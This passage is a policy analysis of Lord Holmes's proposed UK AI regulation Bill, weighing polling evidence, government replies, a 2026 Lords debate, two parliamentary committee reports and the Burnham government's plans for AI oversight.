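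Much of Holmes's evidence is about regulators' capacity. In his post on the launch, he describes a hearing the next day at which the regulators for equality, data protection and communications told a parliamentary committee that AI was changing faster than they could regulate it. The equality regulator's budget had been frozen for more than a decade. Holmes concludes that regulators must be "properly resourced, empowered, and coordinated". His Bill would coordinate them, but it would not give them money or new powers.

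The Tony Blair Institute also found public distrust of AI in its polling. However, it wanted the government to strengthen existing regulators and avoid an all-encompassing AI bill, according to *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI* (Hersey, 2025). Public distrust alone therefore does not show which policy is better.

### Do 89% of the public support his regulator?

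Holmes says in both the briefing and the launch post that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. He credits the figure to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. But the briefing links to the institute's *What do the public think about AI* (2023), a review of evidence published two years before the poll that produced the figure.

The institute surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, reports that 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said this was "not at all" important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* states the result more strongly, as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers".

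As Parker words it, the result does not show support for a new body. Someone could think independent regulation is important and be content for the Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority, which are already independent, to provide it.

The poll should not be dismissed, though, because an earlier survey for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, which NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)* dates to November 2024, pointed the same way. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reported that more than three-quarters of its respondents wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. The 2025 survey also asked about trade-offs. Some 89% agreed that AI products should not go on the market until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down", and only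 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Holmes could make more use of those answers.

Holmes's proposed Authority also falls far short of what people in the survey said they wanted. Large majorities favoured mandatory safety testing (82%) and giving government or regulators the power to remove harmful tools from public access (85%) or halt their use (89%). The Authority would have none of these powers. The Bill also does not describe the Authority as independent, and uses that word only for auditors. The survey is good evidence against the government's policy, but many respondents might also find the Bill too weak.

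### How the case changed

Holmes has adapted his argument for the Bill to events, though the Bill's text has not changed. In 2024 he often started with the Bletchley summit. He called it a success but thought it illogical that it had produced only a voluntary code and that ministers had not then legislated for the AI already affecting people's lives. He wanted the new AI Safety Institute to include philosophers, ethicists and artists alongside the technical experts. During the fight over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, he gave much of his attention to copyright.

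By 2026 Holmes was writing more about public trust and about sovereignty, meaning national control over AI and data. The briefing came two months after the Ada Lovelace poll. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the poll's results appeared a day after the technology minister had effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill. Holmes complained that the government had not defined AI sovereignty, but he did not define it in the briefing either, and his Bill has no provision on it. He also thought that renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute was unhelpful for public trust.

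He has written very little about catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system. At second reading he said the summit had "understandably" focused on safety, then turned to harms that were already happening. In his post on that debate, Holmes (2024) credited Baroness Stowell with "important points" and quoted her complaint that a focus on "existential sci-fi scenarios" had narrowed the idea of AI safety. All eight cases in his 2025 report concern existing technology. In the 2026 briefing, frontier AI appears only in the list of areas where the government might legislate.

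Holmes focuses on present harms, such as software rejecting a job applicant without explanation. Peers can object to these even if they think talk of losing control of AI is fantasy. But this focus leaves him without an argument for testing the most powerful models before release, or for giving anyone the power to stop one.

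## What have ministers, peers and committees answered?

Conservative and Labour ministers have both rejected Holmes's proposed AI law. In 2024 the Conservatives told him it was too early for such a law. By 2026 Labour ministers were arguing that existing regulators should deal with AI because they already understand their own fields.

### Two governments' replies

Viscount Camrose, who answered for the Conservative government at second reading, thought voluntary measures were right for now. He expected a statutory duty on regulators to follow, so he and Holmes disagreed partly about timing. Camrose also objected to particular clauses.

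Labour had promised to move faster. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek legislation on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). This legislation would have been much narrower than Holmes's Bill, applying to a small number of companies and not, for example, to an employer using software to sort CVs. Critics are right that Labour has not kept its promise, but some wrongly describe it as a promise to pass something like the Bill.

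When Holmes asked about legislation in July 2025, Lord Vallance, the science minister, said the government was preparing a consultation. Holmes asked again in November 2025 and March 2026. Between those dates, the technology minister effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill. The consultation had not appeared by June 2026. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked that month when it would start, and the minister's reply did not mention it.

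That minister was Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who was responding on 4 June to a short debate Holmes had secured on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). Lloyd said that AI is a general-purpose technology, so regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In January the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation". It was also paying for pilots, including an AI tool that the medicines regulator was developing to analyse how drugs interact in heart patients.

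The letters went to more regulators than the 13 that the previous government had asked for plans in 2024. But they were mainly about how regulators would help innovation, so a regulator could reply with a good plan and still do little for the young people Holmes had described when he opened the debate, whom AI had rejected for jobs without their knowledge.

Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, pointed out that Lloyd had not explained why Labour had dropped its plan to legislate. She replied that regulators understand the risks to consumers and the state of competition in their own sectors, and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already apply to AI. This is a reasonable case for leaving a bank's software to the Financial Conduct Authority, but it does not explain why Labour dropped the law it had promised for companies that develop the most powerful models, because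 those companies have no sector regulator.

### One regulator or many?

Sixteen peers besides Holmes and the minister spoke in the June debate, which lasted less than an hour. Most wanted some kind of new law but disagreed about what it should do.

Harper and Lord Markham, who spoke last for the Conservatives, opposed a single AI regulator. Markham said AI would affect business, health, education, defence and the media, and that no single body could act across all of them. He thought it "much more manageable" to make each regulator responsible for AI in its own area.

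This argument is strong against a regulator that would take over enforcement in every field, but much weaker against the AI Authority, which would coordinate the existing regulators and leave enforcement to them. The Authority would still need to know enough about each field to notice what that field's regulator was missing, which is why Lord Ranger doubted in 2024 that it could do the job.

Harper opposed a single regulator, but his proposal is closer to the Bill than that suggests. He wanted "a relatively short piece of legislation" requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. Harper would go further than Holmes on this point, because Holmes's principles would bind only the Authority.

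Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted a single set of principles and preferably a single regulator. His example was the legal profession, where AI raises questions about confidentiality, bias, copyright, automated decisions and data storage. He said other sectors face the same questions, so they should start from the same principles and adjust them where necessary. Lloyd answered that a single AI regulator in legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing regulators.

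A better objection to the AI Authority than Markham's is that it would duplicate existing work. The regulators for data protection, competition, finance and communications already work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, as Holmes notes in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation Now*. Ministers could give the forum more staff and invite more regulators to join, without passing an Act or creating a new public body. Holmes would need to show what the Authority could do that a larger forum could not.

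He came close to doing so at the end of the debate, when he asked Lloyd what happens in "a domain with no competent regulator". He also asked how people could expect consistent treatment when they might encounter AI in health, education, tax and benefits. Lloyd answered only the second question. She said regulators have different statutory aims, such as cutting carbon emissions in energy markets, and that consistency is not always "the most appropriate or first-order principle".

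That is a fair reply to anyone who wants identical rules everywhere, and it applies to the Authority, whose jobs would include aligning regulators' approaches. But it works only if every field has a regulator. Recruitment has none of its own, and no member of a forum of regulators would have recruitment as its main job. The government could write to 90 regulators instead of 19 and still miss the fields that have none. Lloyd did not answer Holmes's question, which is the best argument for the Authority.

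Holmes sometimes weakens the point by applying it too broadly. In the same post, he wrote that several regulators without AI expertise "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". The Authority could notice when a field has no regulator, but regulators that lack expertise need money and staff, which his Bill would not supply.

### Who would bear the cost?

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative (not the Lord Young who supported the search for gaps in 2024), argued against new domestic rules for AI. He said red tape would favour established companies that can afford compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". He also said that Britain was third in the world in AI and that heavy rules would put that position at risk.

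His objection applies to the Bill's duties on business, which have no exemption for small firms. Holmes could answer much of it by adding one. The objection has little to do with the Authority, since a body that coordinates regulators costs a start-up almost nothing.

Young also thought companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. He cited Claude Mythos, an AI model with advanced hacking abilities that its developer, Anthropic, had referred to the AI Security Institute for testing. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. He said Anthropic had chosen not to release the model to the public, but "a more blindly profit-driven company" might choose differently. Watson's argument is more convincing, because one company's caution is poor evidence of what its competitors will do.

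Young would have preferred a framework agreed with other countries, starting with the United States and based on the principles of the First Amendment. Markham also worried about acting alone. He called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and did not want Britain to restrict itself while other countries and terrorist groups ignored the rules. That is an argument against slowing the development of powerful AI, and Holmes's Bill would hardly slow it.

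Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports a cross-sector law, was worried about the government's own plans. He said that, according to the King's Speech briefing notes on the regulating for growth Bill, ministers could permanently disapply a law after successful sandbox pilots. He thought this risked becoming a "Henry VIII power grab", in which ministers could change Acts of Parliament through secondary legislation. Holmes's sandboxes are more cautious and would not relax any rule, although his Bill would also give ministers wide powers to rewrite parts of it.

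### A commission first?

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, another Conservative, agreed with Holmes that separate regulators could not settle the moral and economic questions about AI on their own. But she wanted a commission before any bill, modelled on the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology and fertilisation in the 1980s. She thought a Green Paper and a White Paper should follow the commission. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer who spoke about AI in warfare, found this approach persuasive. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, suggested that a committee of both Houses take evidence on a draft bill.

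Holmes also wants public consultation, but under his Bill Parliament would first create the Authority, which would then consult the public. Harding would consult the public first, which makes more sense for questions such as when a machine may decide who gets a liver transplant.

A commission could delay legislation. The Warnock committee reported in 1984, but Parliament did not pass the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act until 1990. Harding herself said that doing nothing was "really dangerous", and Harper warned against repeating the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass. A commission could still work alongside a short Act that dealt with problems people already understand, such as rejected applicants not knowing that software was involved in the decision.

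### Rules for developers

Several peers wanted controls on AI before its release, which the Bill does not offer. Watson called for binding rules on companies developing the most powerful models, and declared that he was one of more than 100 parliamentarians backing ControlAI's campaign. He said the dangers of a model like Mythos begin when a company develops it, so regulating its use comes too late. The Bishop of Hereford also asked for "guardrails at the point of development", and Alexander asked whether ministers would require tests of high-risk AI before release.

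Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, had drafted a private member's bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent body in law. The institute is a unit inside a government department, so a future government could repurpose it or close it overnight. Under the bill, it would test advanced AI before and after release and advise ministers and Parliament. The bill was not drawn in the ballot. If AI systems began designing their successors, he wanted the institute to advise on whether Britain should ban those successors.

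Lloyd praised the institute at length. She said it had tested more than 30 models and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. She promised funding but did not say whether ministers would give the institute a basis in law.

These peers and Holmes were mostly talking about different problems. Tarassenko's bill would not help someone rejected by a CV-sorting tool, and Holmes's Bill would not give anyone access to an unreleased model. Parliament could pass both, but the peers most worried about frontier AI have little reason to choose Holmes's Bill to deal with it.

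Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs the News Media Association, thought ministers should begin by enforcing existing law. He wanted them to make AI companies identify their crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites, so that publishers could find out who was taking their work. Clement-Jones said there were already 274 commercial licences between content providers and AI developers, which is good evidence that paying for material is practical. Lloyd said she feared she would not "do justice" to copyright and did not discuss it further, though the debate had seven minutes left.

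### What two committees want

Two parliamentary committees called for new AI laws in autumn 2026. The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House. Holmes is not one of them. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" and that people harmed in the gaps might get no redress.

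That is almost exactly the problem Holmes describes, but the committee wants a much stronger solution. It called for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator that would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Rijo reports that the regulator could also take systems off the market.

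The committee would set lighter duties for low-risk uses, such as planning a party, and require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would ban some uses outright, including software that infers people's emotions. Rijo reports that the ban would extend to very powerful AI, including superintelligence, that risked causing widespread and very serious harm, for example by evading human control. The exact list would depend on a public consultation.

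The committee's plan would also do more for a rejected job applicant. An employer using AI in a decision that significantly affects someone would have to say so and explain what the AI was for. The committee said that having a "human in the loop" did not by itself count as meaningful human involvement. It also wanted to stop developers from passing legal responsibility to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses often know less than the developers about how the systems work.

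The second committee was the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. It started its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of four large AI developers. Its members concentrated on frontier AI. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, there is no legal power to get access to models or halt their deployment, and incident reporting is not compulsory.

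The committee pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It said several approaches might be needed together, including targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and a framework of digital rights. Its summary did not call for a single new regulator. The committee also said the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks to accept.

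| | Holmes's Bill | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would oversee AI | An AI Authority coordinating existing regulators | A single independent regulator | The government, using several laws together |
| Main powers | Look for gaps, accredit auditors, receive training records | Set codes, require transparency, punish wrongdoing, withdraw systems | Get access to models, restrict or halt their deployment |
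| What it covers | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | The whole supply chain, with stricter duties for higher risks | Mainly frontier AI, including models that companies use only internally |
| Before release | No required test or approval | Prior approval for high-risk systems; some banned | Evidence of safety |

Neither committee mentions Holmes's Bill in its summary. Both agree with him that voluntary arrangements are inadequate, and the human rights committee also agrees that one law should cover every sector. But neither proposed a body whose main job is coordination. Markham's objection to a single regulator applies to the human rights committee's proposal, but largely not to Holmes's AI Authority.

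### Where the Burnham government stands

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, made Kanishka Narayan minister for AI, with a right to attend Cabinet. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left room for an AI bill without promising one. The government missed its 14 November deadline to answer the human rights committee.

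The government's main legislative step so far is the clause it tabled in October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If Parliament passes the clause, the government will be able to inspect AI companies and test their systems, a power that Holmes's Bill would not give to anyone. The clause could also fill one of the gaps that Byrne's committee identified, the lack of legal access to models. The committee said in October that it would assess the new protections proposed for the cyber bill against the evidence it heard (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

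Burnham set out his position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and sent them a letter the same day, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). In the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister quoted advice from the AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham said some people in the AI companies had told him that governments needed to intervene.

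His answer was to seek an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles:

- people must be able to control AI, and to step in when it goes wrong;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks;
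- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Byrne told him that these echoed much of his committee's report.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and lists £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and defending against cyberattacks. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected was carried out with the help of AI, had made this more urgent. He did not announce a cross-sector AI bill.

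International agreement on frontier AI is worth seeking because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Byrne's committee noted that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. That reason does not apply to the cases Holmes usually talks about. A British employer that uses AI to reject an applicant, or a British department that stops somebody's benefits, is already subject to British law, and Parliament could change that law without waiting for the G20.
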